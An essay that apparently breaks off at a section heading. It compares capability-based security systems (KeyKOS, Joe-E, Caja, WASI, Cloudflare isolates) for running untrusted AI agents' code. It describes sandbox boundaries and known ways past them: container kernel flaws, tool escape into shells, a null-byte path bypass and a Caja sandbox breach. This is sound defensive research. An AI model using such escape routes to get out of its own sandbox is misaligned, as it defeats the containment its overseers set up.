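# Compatibility costs in capability systems and in sandboxes for AI agents' code

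## What capability security is and why old software fits it badly

Capability-based security lets a program use a file, a network connection or another program only if it holds a capability for it. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names the resource and carries the right to use it. Researchers have been building operating systems on this principle for six decades, according to the survey *SoK* (2026), and still do not agree on what the capabilities are for. None of those systems displaced Unix or Windows, where a program can access almost anything its user can. Programmers wrote most of today's software for Unix and Windows and assumed it would have that access.

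Capabilities have recently returned in some sandboxes for AI agents (language models that act by running code and calling tools). Nobody has reviewed the code an agent has just written, so it makes sense to give that code access only to what it needs. But agents also rely on old libraries and command-line tools. One explanation for why few people adopted earlier capability systems is that existing software was too hard to run on them. If that is right, the new sandboxes may have the same problem.

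### Capabilities and access control lists

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a capability as an unforgeable ticket that lets whoever presents it use the object it names. An access control list instead belongs to the object and lists the principals, in practice usually user accounts, that may access it. The same paper states the principle of least privilege, that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. KeyKOS, a capability operating system in production from 1983, followed this principle by giving programs no authority beyond the keys they held, as *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture* (Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues) explains.

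Access control lists and capabilities differ in how a program refers to a file. Under access control lists, a program picks a name from a shared namespace and the system decides separately whether to allow the request. A capability both identifies the file and grants permission to use it. Habitat Chronicles (2017) quotes Norm Hardy, one of the KeyKOS designers, as saying "don't separate designation from authority". Both designs can be shown in a table with a row for each program and a column for each file, where each cell lists what that program may do to that file. An access control list is a column and a program's set of capabilities is a row. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that this table is misleading because it leaves out how programs refer to files. Access control lists are also coarse in practice. Someone has to write the lists, so they name accounts,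 which change rarely, and every program started from an account gets the same permissions.

Miller and colleagues use the term ambient authority for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. In their example, the Unix call `open()`, the caller supplies a file name but no credentials, and whether the call succeeds depends on the account the program runs under. Ambient authority exposes programs to the confused deputy problem. In the classic example, a compiler has permission to write to a billing file named BILL. A user tells the compiler to write its output to "BILL", and it destroys the billing records because its own permission allows the write. If the compiler had required a capability for the output file, the user could not have provided one for BILL.

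Unix does contain something close to a capability. After `open()` succeeds, the program holds a file descriptor, which Miller and colleagues consider nearly equivalent to one. The trouble is that programs normally get their descriptors by asking for them by name. (Linux also has a feature called "capabilities", a fixed set of flags for administrators' powers such as changing the owner of any file. It is a different thing.)

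### One script and its ambient authority

An office worker might ask a coding agent for a script like the Python one below. It loads pandas, a widely used data library, reads a table of sales, fetches exchange rates over HTTPS, adds a column in dollars and records the change with the version-control program git. The letters mark the lines that rely on ambient authority.

```python
import json, subprocess                          # A
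from http.client import HTTPSConnection          # A
import pandas as pd                              # A

sales = pd.read_csv("sales.csv")                 # B
web = HTTPSConnection("rates.example")
web.request("GET", "/usd.json")                  # C
rates = json.load(web.getresponse())
sales["usd"] = sales["amount"] * sales["currency"].map(rates)
sales.to_csv("sales.csv", index=False)           # B
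subprocess.run(["git", "commit", "-am", "Add dollars"])   # D
```

| Lines | What the script takes from its surroundings | What the caller would hand over instead |
|---|---|---|
| A | The right to search the package folders and run what is there with the script's full authority | A read-only handle to a folder with Python's own modules, pandas and its dependencies |
| B | The right to turn any file name into an open file | One open file, readable and writable |
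| C | The right to look up any host and connect to it | A connection to the rates service, or an object whose only method returns the rates |
| D | The right to find and start any installed program, with all the user's reach | An object that can commit to this one repository |

A capability version would begin with something like `def main(packages, sales_file, rates, repo)`. The capability language E works this way. In a mailing-list post also headed *Capability Myths Demolished*, Frantz describes how an E program receives its authority at its main entry point, and anyone who wants to keep it off the network starts it without the network capability.

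The B lines are easy to convert, because pandas accepts an open file in place of a name. Converting them is also useful, because `read_csv` accepts web addresses too, so a "file name" from an untrusted source can make the script access the network. Line C raises a design question, because network connections do not nest the way folders do. An older manual for Wasmtime, a runtime for the WebAssembly format described below, describes two options. The caller could create the connections before the program starts, as an earlier system called CloudABI did, or could give the program a capability for a set of permitted ports, addresses or protocols.

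Lines A and D are harder because they bring in other people's code. pandas and its dependencies make ambient calls, and someone writing a ten-line script probably doesn't know which. Git reads settings from the user's home folder and runs any hook scripts it finds in the repository, so a capability to start git barely limits what git can then access. An early capability-based version of Rust's standard library, documented on Docs.rs, replaced file and network calls with directory and network objects. Its list of open questions still included whether to offer a way to start other programs.

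Capabilities are difficult to use with existing code, but for new code they can be less work than access control lists, as the web-infrastructure company Cloudflare argued when it explained its own design. With access control lists, a developer has to point the program at the resource and then separately give the program permission to use it. Developers forget the second step until something breaks, and many give up and allow everything. A capability combines the two steps.

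### Where agents run code

An agent sandbox runs an agent's code and tools so that they can affect only what someone has chosen to expose. *SideKernel* (2026) sorts sandboxes by whether the boundary lies inside the host's own kernel (the core of its operating system), inside a language runtime, or around a separate kernel. Containers, a popular choice, share the host's kernel, so a single kernel flaw can be enough for an escape (*Containing the Autonomous Operator*, 2026). Any boundary fails if something can go around it, such as a tool that escapes into an unrestricted shell (*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, 2026). A sandbox need not involve capabilities and can simply be a boundary around ordinary software. For example, *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes coding agents in the style of OpenAI's Codex as running each task in a cloud sandbox with its own copy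 of the files, network restrictions and resource quotas.

WebAssembly, or Wasm, is a portable instruction format into which compilers can translate C, Rust and other languages. A Wasm program has its own memory but no built-in way to open a file or a network connection. W3C's *WebAssembly JavaScript Interface* explains that the core specification leaves all interaction with the outside to the host, and the program can call only the functions the host supplies. This suits a capability system but doesn't guarantee one, because a host could restore ambient authority by supplying a function that opens any file by name. *Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) describes a strict use of Wasm in which a language model writes a small program and the service runs it with access to one outside function, through which every side effect must pass.

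WASI, the WebAssembly System Interface, does use capabilities. It is a standard set of host functions for files, clocks, sockets and similar services. Under the WASI design principles, unforgeable handles represent outside resources, and the aim is that a program can't obtain a handle merely by supplying a name. In the first release, the host opens certain folders before the program starts. A support library can then match file names against those folders, so line B may survive as written. The second release turned each kind of access into a separate import that the host can withhold. The third relaxed the rules for networking. According to WASI's *Security* page, the host still grants access to the program as a whole, but code inside no longer passes a network handle to each call. This is more convenient, and it makes network authority ambient within the program.

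Pyodide is the standard Python interpreter compiled to Wasm, for use in a browser or another JavaScript host, though not every package works there. It puts a boundary around Python code, but code inside still opens files by name, by default in a file system that exists only in memory. What the code can reach outside the boundary depends on the host. Pyodide's *JavaScript API* documents that Python code can reach JavaScript's global objects unless the developer substitutes something narrower. Chatham (2025) notes in *PEP 776* that Pyodide's command-line version mounts the host's entire file system.

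An isolate is a separate instance of a JavaScript engine with its own memory. Varda, Pai and Gupta of Cloudflare report in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* that an isolate is ready within milliseconds and needs only a few megabytes, whereas a container needs hundreds of milliseconds and hundreds of megabytes. An isolate by itself is only a boundary, and Cloudflare adds capabilities to it. The host passes objects called stubs into the isolate, and when code there calls a stub's method, the method runs in the host. According to Cloudflare's *Bindings* page, nobody can forge a stub, and the only way to get one is to receive it. For line C, the host would pass in a stub with one method that returns the rates, and switch off all other network access.

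A microVM, such as the well-known Firecracker, is a small, fast-starting virtual machine with its own minimal Linux kernel. It too is only a boundary around the code, so the script runs unchanged if someone has installed pandas and git inside, copied in the repository and left the network on. Everything inside has ambient authority over everything else inside. If the user adds a password for the company's git server so that the agent can publish its work, pandas can read the password too.

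### Four kinds of compatibility cost

Compatibility cost is the extra work, lost function or lost speed of running existing software in a system it was not written for. It takes four forms, which fall on different people.

The most direct incompatibility is a missing interface. If the runtime has no way to start another program, line D fails whatever authority the caller grants, and the user loses the function until someone builds a substitute. With rewriting, the program's author has to change the source so that it accepts objects where it used to look up names. With wrapping, or taming, the platform's maintainers instead restrict a library so that code using it gains no authority it was not given, as Google's Caja project did for JavaScript. Cloudflare's developers do a little of this whenever they give an agent storage, since they must first write a class that exposes selected methods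 and confines each customer to its own data.

The fourth is lost speed, which recurs every time the program runs. LWN reports that older capability designs lost time looking up each capability in a table, and that CHERI, a family of processor extensions, avoids this delay. Sandboxes without capabilities can be slow too. According to *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, gVisor, which puts a substitute kernel between a container and the host, slows programs that make many system calls. The capability-based product has an advantage at start-up, because an isolate starts far faster than a container.

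### The argument in four premises

A rough version of the case appears in HackerNoon's *The Kernel Is Where Sovereignty Lives*, a commentary which holds that fitting capabilities to Unix was expensive and broke things, and which connects that history to AI agents. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Capability systems made existing software costly to run.
2. That cost, more than other causes, limited their adoption.
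3. Capability-based agent runtimes impose the same kinds of cost.
4. Developers respond by granting broad permissions or by choosing microVMs.

Conclusion: capability-based agent runtimes will stay marginal too.

We can test premise 1 against porting records. Large patches, abandoned ports and measured slowdowns would support it, while old programs that ran nearly unchanged at close to normal speed would be evidence against it. Moving a program between two conventional systems also takes work, so a fair comparison has to account for that.

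Premise 2 is a causal claim and much harder to establish. The best support would be statements from customers or developers at the time that they rejected a capability system because it would not run their programs. A system that ran old software well and declined anyway would be strong evidence against the premise. The HackerNoon piece itself gives a rival explanation, that the confused deputy problem was manageable for most software. If few people felt they needed capabilities, effortless porting would not have led them to adopt these systems.

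Ordinary agent work that fails or slows down in these runtimes but succeeds on plain Linux would support premise 3, though less so if small adjustments fix the problem. Some failures may not be due to capability security. Chatham reports that Python compiled for JavaScript hosts cannot copy a running process with the standard `fork()` call and has trouble with threads and networking. Those gaps come from Wasm and browsers, and Pyodide has them even though it is not a capability system. They still make the runtime less useful, but a capability runtime built on something else might not have them.

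Premise 4 needs evidence of why people choose broad grants or microVMs, as well as evidence that they do. A broad grant is a permission much wider than the task needs, such as permission to run any shell command so that line D will work. Such a grant supports the premise if a narrower one had blocked the tool, but much less if the user was only tired of being asked. The reason for choosing microVMs matters too. Varda and colleagues concede that security bugs are more common in V8, the JavaScript engine behind their isolates, than in typical virtual-machine software, so a company might choose microVMs for security without considering compatibility.

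Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion is a forecast by analogy with earlier systems. Those systems had to run programs that people already owned, whereas an agent can write a new program for each task, to whatever interface it finds. "Marginal" also needs a definition, because Cloudflare counts Android's Binder and Chrome's Mojo, the internal messaging layers of two very widely used products, as capability systems that most developers never see. The forecast is therefore about how much of agents' work will run in sandboxes where the code itself has to handle capabilities directly.

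## Taming existing libraries: E, Joe-E and Caja

Java and JavaScript are already close to capability languages, because a program can use an object only through a reference, which it can't forge. Their standard libraries undo this by giving all code ambient authority over files or the web page. Capability versions of these languages therefore kept most of the language and tamed the libraries. Their history is a fairly good test of premise 1, that capability systems made existing software hard to run, because the results aren't confounded by new hardware or a new operating system.

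### Taming one class

*Joe-E* (Mettler, Wagner and Close, 2010) describes a subset of Java in which all authority comes from references. A program called the verifier reads the source code and rejects any class, constructor, method or field that isn't in the taming database, an approved list that someone has to write by hand.

A `File` object resembles a capability because it stands for one file or folder. But `new File("sales.csv")` turns a string into access to whatever file has that name, as the B lines of the earlier script do. Joe-E removes this constructor, so a Joe-E program has to receive its `File` objects from its caller.

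The reviewer then goes through what a program can do with a `File` it has properly received. Reading the file or getting its length is fine. Joe-E removes `getParentFile()` too, because it returns the folder above, and a program that calls it repeatedly can reach the root of the disk and from there everything else.

The constructor `new File(dir, "child")` is harder to deal with. Opening a named file inside a folder you already hold is just what a capability program should do, and Java has no other constructor for it. But if `dir` is null, Java reads the second argument as an absolute path, and the program can open any file on the disk. Mettler and colleagues refused the constructor and put a wrapper in Joe-E's own library, written in unrestricted Java. In outline it works like this:

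```java
static File file(File dir, String child) {
    if (dir == null) throw new NullPointerException();
    checkName(child);               // refuses ".."
    return new File(dir, child);
}
```

Even this short wrapper had a security hole. The project's page, *joe-e*, reports a later fix for names that contain a null byte. Java treats a null byte as an ordinary character, but the underlying C routines stop reading there. A program could therefore use a null byte to disguise `..`, the name for the parent folder, and get past the check to reach that folder.

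Someone has to review the list again for each new version of the library. Joe-E's developers released a new taming database for Java 6 and changed the verifier with it to avoid leaving a gap. Java 7 added a `toPath()` method to `File`, and the object it returns gives access to the whole file system. Joe-E blocks new methods until someone reviews them, so a late review leaves programmers without some functionality but doesn't endanger them. However, an approved method can become unsafe if a new release changes what it does.

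### What taming cost E and Joe-E

E had to tame Java's libraries before Joe-E did. E programs run on Java's virtual machine and can call Java classes, but only as E's own taming database allows. Mettler and colleagues report that security reviewers examining the DarpaBrowser, a web browser written in E, found that the database allowed some methods that leaked authority. The Joe-E team checked each method before enabling it and refused it when in doubt, but still thought they might have allowed an unsafe one. They call the difficulty of taming "a substantial weakness in our approach".

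Joe-E's designers don't say how many classes or methods they allowed and refused. They describe the tamed part of Java's library as small but sufficient for useful programs, and they expected only a relatively small fraction of Java's own classes to pass the verifier unmodified.

Joe-E also restricts the language. Static fields, which any code can read, may hold only data that never changes. Exceptions can't carry capabilities, because an exception travels up to callers that were never meant to have them. Joe-E also bans the `finally` keyword, which runs clean-up code after a failure. An attacker could otherwise exhaust the memory while another object was halfway through an update, then use a `finally` block to exploit its inconsistent state. Ordinary Java code uses `finally` and changeable static fields all the time. Replacing `finally` takes a few extra lines, which Mettler and colleagues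 say was no serious problem in their own programs. Joe-E programs run only slightly slower, since the verifier does most of its work before they start.

The Joe-E team's experience with real code is limited to two applications. They ported an HTML parsing library of over 10,000 lines, and they describe Waterken, a web application server with about 13,000 lines in Joe-E and 4,000 in plain Java. Reviewers have to trust the plain Java completely, and it makes up nearly a quarter of the server. The team considered teaching programmers to design around capabilities the greatest challenge.

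None of this measures how much work it takes to port a typical old Java program. Mettler and colleagues ruled out porting such programs as a goal, because most old code would fail the verifier and code that passed often wouldn't be structured to benefit from Joe-E. This gives some support to premise 1. They chose a subset of Java because programmers are reluctant to abandon their existing languages and code, yet they still intended Joe-E for new code.

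### How Caja confined JavaScript

Compatibility with old code mattered more for Caja. Websites wanted to show gadgets, small applications by outside developers, but a script placed directly in a page can do whatever the page can. *Caja* (Miller, Samuel and colleagues, 2008) describes a subset of JavaScript that would let a site include such scripts safely. It offers a small language called Cajita for new code, and the larger Caja so that developers could port old code without much difficulty.

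Caja's translator starts by rejecting what it can't make safe. This includes the `with` statement, which makes it hard to tell which variable a name refers to, and any name ending in two underscores, because Firefox uses such names for powerful internal properties. It then rewrites the rest of the script so that each use of an object passes through Caja's run-time library:

```javascript
item.price = 5;                  // as the developer wrote it
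___.setPub(item, "price", 5);    // roughly what the browser runs
```

The library function throws an error if the property is private or the object is frozen, meaning its properties can't be changed. Caja freezes the built-in objects that all scripts share, so one gadget can't change how arrays work for another or use those objects to leave it messages. Caja turns any name the script hasn't defined, such as `document`, into a property of an "imports" object that the host page supplies, so the script has no `document` unless the host includes one.

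Most gadgets need to draw on the page, however, which raises the `getParentFile()` problem again. Every element of a web page has a link back to the whole document, so a script with one real element can reach all of them. West (2008), in *Some Thoughts Regarding Caja*, explains that Caja instead gives scripts wrapper objects that represent page elements and events and include their own checks. Caja also turns the gadget's HTML into JavaScript calls that build the page piece by piece. West disliked this because a simple search form would stop working for anyone with JavaScript switched off. He preferred a rival project, ADsafe, which checked scripts against a set of rules and left them unchanged, much as Joe-E does.

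Old code that broke Caja's rules usually stopped with an error, which at least showed the developer where to look. The Caja specification by Miller and colleagues also lists "gotchas", where code keeps running but behaves differently. For instance, two point objects made by the same constructor normally share one `getX` method, so comparing `a.getX` with `b.getX` gives true. Caja ties each method to its own object, so the same comparison gives false.

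Caja's specification asks for common operations to run close to full speed but includes no measurements. In their 2010 talk *On the (Same) Origin of Scripties*, Nagra and Samuel attributed Caja's overhead to bulkier code, run-time checks and the layer of substitute page objects. They expected most of it to go away because the next JavaScript standard, ECMAScript 5, had a strict mode and a built-in way to freeze objects, which would let Caja check most scripts without rewriting them.

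Caja was deployed very widely despite its overhead and restrictions. In December 2008 Yahoo launched a platform for outside applications on My Yahoo! and Yahoo! Mail, and used Caja to protect users. Ben Laurie, one of Caja's designers, put the number of users at 275 million (quoted in Willison, *Posts tagged caja*) and guessed that this made Caja the most widely used capability language ever. The platform was new, so developers were probably writing many of its applications from scratch, and Yahoo could set the rules before there was much code to break.

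### Google Apps Script switches to iframes

Google's own use of Caja is a better test, because Google could compare Caja with an alternative in the same product. Apps Script lets people automate and extend Google's office applications, and its HtmlService lets a script show web pages. HtmlService had three modes, two of them based on Caja. EMULATED imitated ECMAScript 5 strict mode on older browsers, and NATIVE used the browser's own strict mode. The third mode, IFRAME, put the script's page in an iframe (a web page nested inside another) and relied on the browser to keep the two pages separate.

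| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| February 2014 | EMULATED stops being the default |
| December 2014 | Google announces IFRAME mode |
| 13 October 2015 | Google deprecates both Caja modes |
| 12 November 2015 | IFRAME becomes the default for new scripts |
| 10 December 2015 | EMULATED ends |
| 6 July 2016 | NATIVE ends and every script uses IFRAME |

In *Google Apps Script*, Gupta (2015), the product's manager, gave the reasons. Iframes made user interfaces faster, let developers choose from a variety of JavaScript libraries and offered more capabilities, in the everyday sense of the word. Google's reference page *Enum SandboxMode* likewise describes IFRAME as the fastest mode, with many fewer restrictions. Premise 1 predicts compatibility costs of this kind, and here the company that built the capability system reports them.

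The amount of speed at stake is harder to establish. In *Google Apps Script HtmlService Performance*, French timed one upload form under NATIVE mode and found that it took about 8 seconds to appear and another 4 to finish loading. The same form on Google's ordinary file hosting usually took 1.4 seconds in all. Caja can't account for the whole difference, because HtmlService also fetched the script files one after another, while the hosted page fetched them in parallel, and French was testing from New Zealand over a slow line. Moving files into the Apps Script project brought the time down to 5 or 6 seconds. French still decided to avoid HtmlService wherever possible, and a developer in that position isn't going to work out how much of the delay Caja caused.

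Leaving Caja took comparatively little work. Gupta expected many scripts to need no changes. Others needed small repairs, such as loading scripts over HTTPS and specifying where links should open, according to Google's *HTML Service*. Google's *Migrating to IFRAME Sandbox Mode* warns that forms also behaved differently, because the browser no longer blocked their submission by default. The new mode did not support Internet Explorer 9.

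Caja's designers had rejected iframes because they separate a gadget from the page around it, and the designers wanted the two to share objects safely. That separation was probably only a small problem for Apps Script pages, which mostly exchange data with their own script on Google's servers. It would have been a bigger problem for some other sites. Bombach (2016), in *Can Caja still be used in production?*, was still considering Caja as a way to put students' widgets on a busy front page without filling it with iframes.

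### Why Google archived Caja

By then Bombach had heard that Google was keeping Caja running but adding no new features. Google archived the project on 31 January 2021. In its notice, Google said that nobody had actively maintained Caja or kept it up to date with research on web security, and that its own engineers and outside researchers had reported several vulnerabilities as a result. The notice doesn't mention speed or broken scripts. Google pointed users of Caja's HTML and CSS sanitizers to its Closure toolkit, which cleans up untrusted content but can't run somebody else's program with limited authority.

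One of those vulnerabilities shows why Caja needed so much upkeep. Once browsers supported ECMAScript 5, part of Caja called SES (Secure ECMAScript) could run scripts without always rewriting them, as Nagra and Samuel had hoped. Browsers then added new ways to run code from a string, including the `import` expression. SES had no defence against features its developers hadn't known about, and Reid (2017), in *Caja Security Advisory 2017-11-14*, called the result a complete breach of the sandbox. The fix was to parse and rewrite every script again, which lost some of the benefit of SES. Joe-E's verifier would have refused an unfamiliar library method, but Caja's developers had to anticipate every addition browser makers might make to the language, a problem they had already listed in 2008.

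They depended on browser makers in other ways too. Mozilla (2015) fixed a Firefox bug that made some locked objects changeable again and so let scripts get around Caja. Caja also gave forbidden HTML elements harmless new names, but Reid (2019) reported in *Caja Security Advisory 2019-06-06* that renaming an element could change how the browser read the text inside it and let unfiltered markup through.

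Compatibility and maintenance are hard to separate in Caja's case, because much of the maintenance consisted of taming again whatever the browsers had changed. This was compatibility work that fell to the platform's developers instead of its users. Google decided how many people to assign to it, and a better-staffed Caja might have lasted. Still, the order of events suggests that compatibility mattered first. Apps Script left Caja for reasons of speed and function more than four years before Google closed the project, which it had by then stopped developing. Caja also lost Google Wave, a collaboration product. *Google Caja*, a recollection by a member of the original team, describes a successful demonstration inside Wave two days before Google cancelled it.

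Caja is therefore good evidence for premise 1 and weaker evidence for premise 2, which says that compatibility limited adoption more than anything else. Browser makers maintain iframes for everyone at no cost to Google. Even if Caja had run every old script at full speed, Google would still have needed a reason to pay for a second sandbox when free iframes were good enough for Apps Script.

### Strict mode and Hardened JavaScript

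Supporters can reply that Caja's ideas did better than its code. *Google Caja* credits Mark Miller, one of the designers, with getting `Object.freeze` into the JavaScript standard. Strict mode is also in the standard, so every current browser includes features that Caja once had to imitate, and programmers use them without learning about capabilities.

SES also continued outside Google, and its successors are now called Hardened JavaScript. Agoric funds the work and uses it to run smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that handle money for people who don't trust each other. The cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask uses it to confine outside packages and plug-ins. The business-software company Salesforce also worked on SES. In January 2019, a participant in the Google Group *Google Caja Discuss* wrote that neither Agoric nor Salesforce was likely to put fixes back into the original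 SES. A year later, a thread there on Caja's performance ended with the "broad conclusion" that the answer was not Caja, and with a pointer to the discussions of SES.

The need has grown since 2008. Van Cutsem points out in *Designing “least-authority” JavaScript apps* that JavaScript now runs on servers, desktops and embedded devices as well as in web pages. Programs on these platforms commonly include packages written by strangers from npm, the main public collection of JavaScript code. In 2018 an attacker added code for stealing cryptocurrency to a dependency of `event-stream`, a popular npm package, and Miller argued on the Caja list that least authority would have prevented the damage.

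Ordinary npm packages can still break under Hardened JavaScript, in ways similar to those seen under Caja. Hardened JavaScript freezes the built-in objects before untrusted code runs, so a package that adds its own methods to arrays will fail unless the developer runs it before the freeze. A package that expects to find the network or the file system as a global object will fail unless the host provides one. Plenty of old code also gives an object its own `toString` by simple assignment, which JavaScript doesn't allow if the inherited method is read-only, as it is after the freeze. Hardened JavaScript works around the most common cases of this problem. A package that only computes and doesn't modify shared objects should run unchanged.

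Users of Hardened JavaScript tend to have something valuable to protect and some control over which packages they include. A malicious package could empty the accounts of a blockchain company's customers, which is far worse than the nuisance of an incompatible one. Apps Script developers who wanted a faster form faced much smaller risks, so it isn't surprising that they judged the tradeoff differently from Agoric.

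### Wrappers and request filters for agents

Someone who gives an agent access to an outside service can filter the agent's own network requests or give it a wrapper that performs specific actions for it. Caja's users had the same choice. A code example in *A lighter, more easily deployable version of Caja* (2013), a thread on the project's mailing list, shows a host page using both with a gadget it loads. The page sets a network policy, which filters requests the gadget makes itself, although the policy in this example allows everything. The page also gives the gadget an `api` object, a wrapper with a single tamed function that the gadget can call to make the host show the user a message.

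Suppose an agent should be able to open pull requests (proposed changes) in one repository on a company's git server, but do nothing else there. To build a wrapper, a developer writes a class with one method, `openPullRequest(branch, title)`. The host keeps the password and the repository's name, and gives the agent's code only an object with that method. With a filter, the agent's code instead sends ordinary HTTP requests through a proxy, which adds the password and blocks any request the developer hasn't allowed.

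Cloudflare's engineers, whose stubs are wrappers of this kind, find a wrapper easier than a filter. A wrapper's author has to think about only one operation. A filter's author has to know the server's interface well enough to tell from each request's address, method and contents what the server will do. That is simple for the exchange rates on line C of the earlier script, where the agent needs only one address. It is difficult when a service accepts every operation at the same address and distinguishes them only in the request body, or when there are two ways to merge a change and the author knows only one. The author can block everything unfamiliar, as Joe-E does, but still has to check whether the permitted requests have gained new options.

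The filter is better for existing software. Git and most client libraries can send their requests through a proxy with little or no change, whereas a wrapper is useful only to code written to call it. A developer who chooses the wrapper also has to replace line D, where the script starts git itself, with a call to `repo.commit()` or something similar. This again means rewriting code, but only one line, and an agent that knows about the wrapper can write the call correctly the first time.

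Wrappers can leak too. Caja had an optional taming for `google.load`, which loads Google's programming interfaces. Reid (2016), in *Caja security advisory 2016-05-31*, reported that the tamed version didn't check its arguments strictly enough, so a gadget could use it to call other functions on the host page. An `openPullRequest` method would have the same weakness if it pasted the pull request's title into a shell command on the host. Taly, Mitchell and colleagues (2011), in *Automated Analysis of Security-Critical JavaScript APIs*, worked on automatically checking whether untrusted code can get around an interface like this. For one method with two arguments, a developer can also do much of that checking by reading the code, which Joe-E's reviewers could not realistically do for the whole Java library.

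## Guest environments and the decline of KeyKOS

Joe-E and Caja worked inside a programming language, so anyone with an old program had to make it follow the new rules. An operating system can instead run the old program unchanged by imitating the system it was written for, and such an imitation is called a guest environment. KeyKOS had several, which makes it a good test of premise 2, that compatibility costs limited the adoption of capability systems more than anything else did. If old programs ran well on KeyKOS and customers still didn't adopt it, they must have had other reasons.

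### Keys, domains and keepers

Tymshare, a Californian company that sold time on shared computers, began developing KeyKOS, at first called Gnosis, in 1975. Tymshare's customers didn't trust one another. In the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with Ann Hardy* (2012), Hardy, a former vice-president of Tymshare, recalls that they included both Ford and General Motors. Divisions of General Motors also competed with each other, and complained angrily if another got hold of their data.

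A KeyKOS program runs in a domain, which is roughly a process with sixteen slots for keys, KeyKOS's term for capabilities. In *KeyKOS Architecture*, Norm Hardy (1985) lists things that a process has on most systems but a domain lacks. For example, a domain has no access to a terminal or to its owner's directory unless someone gives it the key.

A domain also has no system calls except the few that send messages through keys. If a program makes any other system call, or divides by zero, the KeyKOS kernel stops it and passes the problem to the program's keeper, which is another domain. The kernel leaves the response to the keeper, which can act as a debugger, end the program, or supply the result the program expected and let it continue. A keeper that supplies the right result for every UNIX system call is equivalent to UNIX for the program.

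### How KeyNIX ran UNIX programs

In July 1990 Key Logic, the company that had taken over KeyKOS, started to build a keeper of this kind for a workstation from the Japanese manufacturer Omron. It called the prototype KeyNIX. Suppose a UNIX program on this machine opens the file `sales.csv`. From the account that Bomberger and colleagues give, the steps are roughly these:

1. The program executes the usual trap instruction for a system call. The KeyKOS kernel doesn't know what `open` means, so it stops the program's domain.
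2. The kernel sends the UNIX Keeper a message containing the program's registers. With it come a key that gives control over the stopped domain and a "resume" key that can restart it.
3. The keeper works out that the call is `open` and finds the file name. It already holds a key to the root of the UNIX file system, and it sends the request there.
4. The domains that make up the file system look up the name, part by part, until the keeper receives a key to the file's contents. The keeper records the open file in a table.
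5. The keeper puts the result where the program expects it and uses the resume key. The program carries on from its next instruction.

KeyNIX runs UNIX programs unmodified and adds no code to their memory. The X Window System, compilers, shells and file utilities all ran from binaries that Key Logic had copied from the existing UNIX system.

A single developer built KeyNIX in six months, without looking at the UNIX source code but drawing on an earlier port of Minix, a small UNIX-like system. KeyNIX was about 16,000 lines of C, a little less than KeyKOS's own kernel. Key Logic had to do this work only once, whereas without a guest environment the author of every UNIX program would have had to do some compatibility work.

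Bomberger and colleagues describe KeyNIX as "99% compatible" with Omron's version of BSD 4.3, the Berkeley variety of UNIX, but they don't say what they counted. They supported only the system calls that X, the C shell, `ls` and similar programs needed. Some of those calls were barely implemented. The call that reports how much computer time a program has used always returned the same numbers, because the C shell makes the call but works regardless of the result. The `ps` command lists running processes by reading the kernel's memory, so KeyNIX simulated just enough of that memory for `ps` to work. KeyNIX also returned directory entries in alphabetical order, which users could notice in programs that don't sort their listings. The 99% figure is probably a judgement about the programs Key Logic tried.

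KeyNIX had two larger gaps. Omron's UNIX was based on Mach 2.5, a research operating system, and programs compiled for it contained start-up code that KeyNIX didn't support. Their owners had to relink them with new start-up code and new versions of two library routines. This didn't require recompiling, but it required the object files, which a customer who had bought a finished program might not have. KeyNIX also had no networking, and few people would have bought a UNIX workstation in 1990 that couldn't join a network. Bomberger and colleagues thought networking would be straightforward to add, and they may have been right.

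### Where KeyNIX was slow and where it was fast

Key Logic compared KeyNIX with Mach 2.5 on the same type of machine. A figure below 1 means that KeyNIX was slower.

| Operation | What it does | KeyNIX speed relative to Mach 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| `open`, `close` | Opens a file and closes it again | 0.26 |
| `getpid` | Returns the number of the current process | 0.4 |
| Pipe | Passes data from one program to another and back | 0.56 |
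| `fork`, `exit` | Copies a process and ends the copy | 6.4 |
| Disk test | Writes and reads a one-megabyte file ten times | 6.5 |
| `exec` | Replaces the program in a process with a new one | 11.6 |
| `sbrk` | Gives a process more memory and takes it back | 14 |

The `getpid` result shows the basic overhead of a keeper. The call does almost nothing, so nearly all its time is spent reaching the code that handles it and returning. On Mach 2.5 that code was in the kernel, while KeyNIX had to switch to a different domain. Key Logic could have avoided the switch by putting the code in a library inside each program, but then existing binaries would no longer have run unchanged.

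Pipes were slow because of UNIX signals, which Bomberger and colleagues call the most difficult part of the implementation. A signal can arrive at any moment, for instance when a user presses Ctrl-C to stop a program. But a KeyKOS domain handles one message at a time and accepts no others while it waits for a reply. If the UNIX Keeper called the terminal directly and waited for someone to type, it couldn't receive the signal until they did. KeyNIX therefore had small queue domains between the keeper and any slow device. The keeper sent its request to the queue and could receive other messages until the queue reported that the work was done. A pipe has a program at each end, so it needed a queue at each end, and the data had to pass through both. The team later realised that these queues were unnecessary, because UNIX doesn't guarantee when a signal will arrive, and a correct program can't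 rely on one to interrupt a system call.

The poor result for `open` came from an experiment. UNIX keeps a record called an inode for every file and directory, and Key Logic gave each inode its own domain, partly to see how far it could take the idea of small separate domains. Looking up each part of a file name then took one exchange of messages with the inode's domain and another with the directory's, which added four domain switches to one of the busiest loops in UNIX. The team had expected the simpler code to make up for the switching, but admitted they were wrong.

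They thought that a single domain for all of a file system's directories and inodes would probably have been faster than Mach. This would have been the easiest way to speed up that part of the guest, but it would have given up some of the separation that KeyKOS was designed to provide, since an error in that one domain could affect every file.

KeyNIX did well where it could rely on the strengths of KeyKOS. Key Logic had carefully optimised the creation of domains, which helped `fork`. KeyKOS also saved the state of the entire machine, including running programs, every few minutes, rather than writing to the disk whenever a program wrote to a file. Between saves, it kept changes in memory where it could. The disk test therefore partly measured how much disk work KeyKOS could put off, but even when the team made it save everything during the test, it was 5.9 times as fast as Mach. The saves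 also let the system recover quickly after a power cut. At a trade show in 1990, Key Logic's staff pulled the plug on their UNIX system whenever visitors asked, and within 30 seconds of the power returning it was running again with the same windows on the screen.

These are a vendor's figures for its own prototype, and Bomberger and colleagues say that anyone choosing a system for production would need a more careful comparison. They timed single operations, not complete jobs such as compiling a large program. Their impression was that someone editing text and running shell scripts under X wouldn't notice a significant difference between the two systems. If that is right, the guest's overhead was tolerable even in a first version with known mistakes.

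### Why Key Logic found few customers

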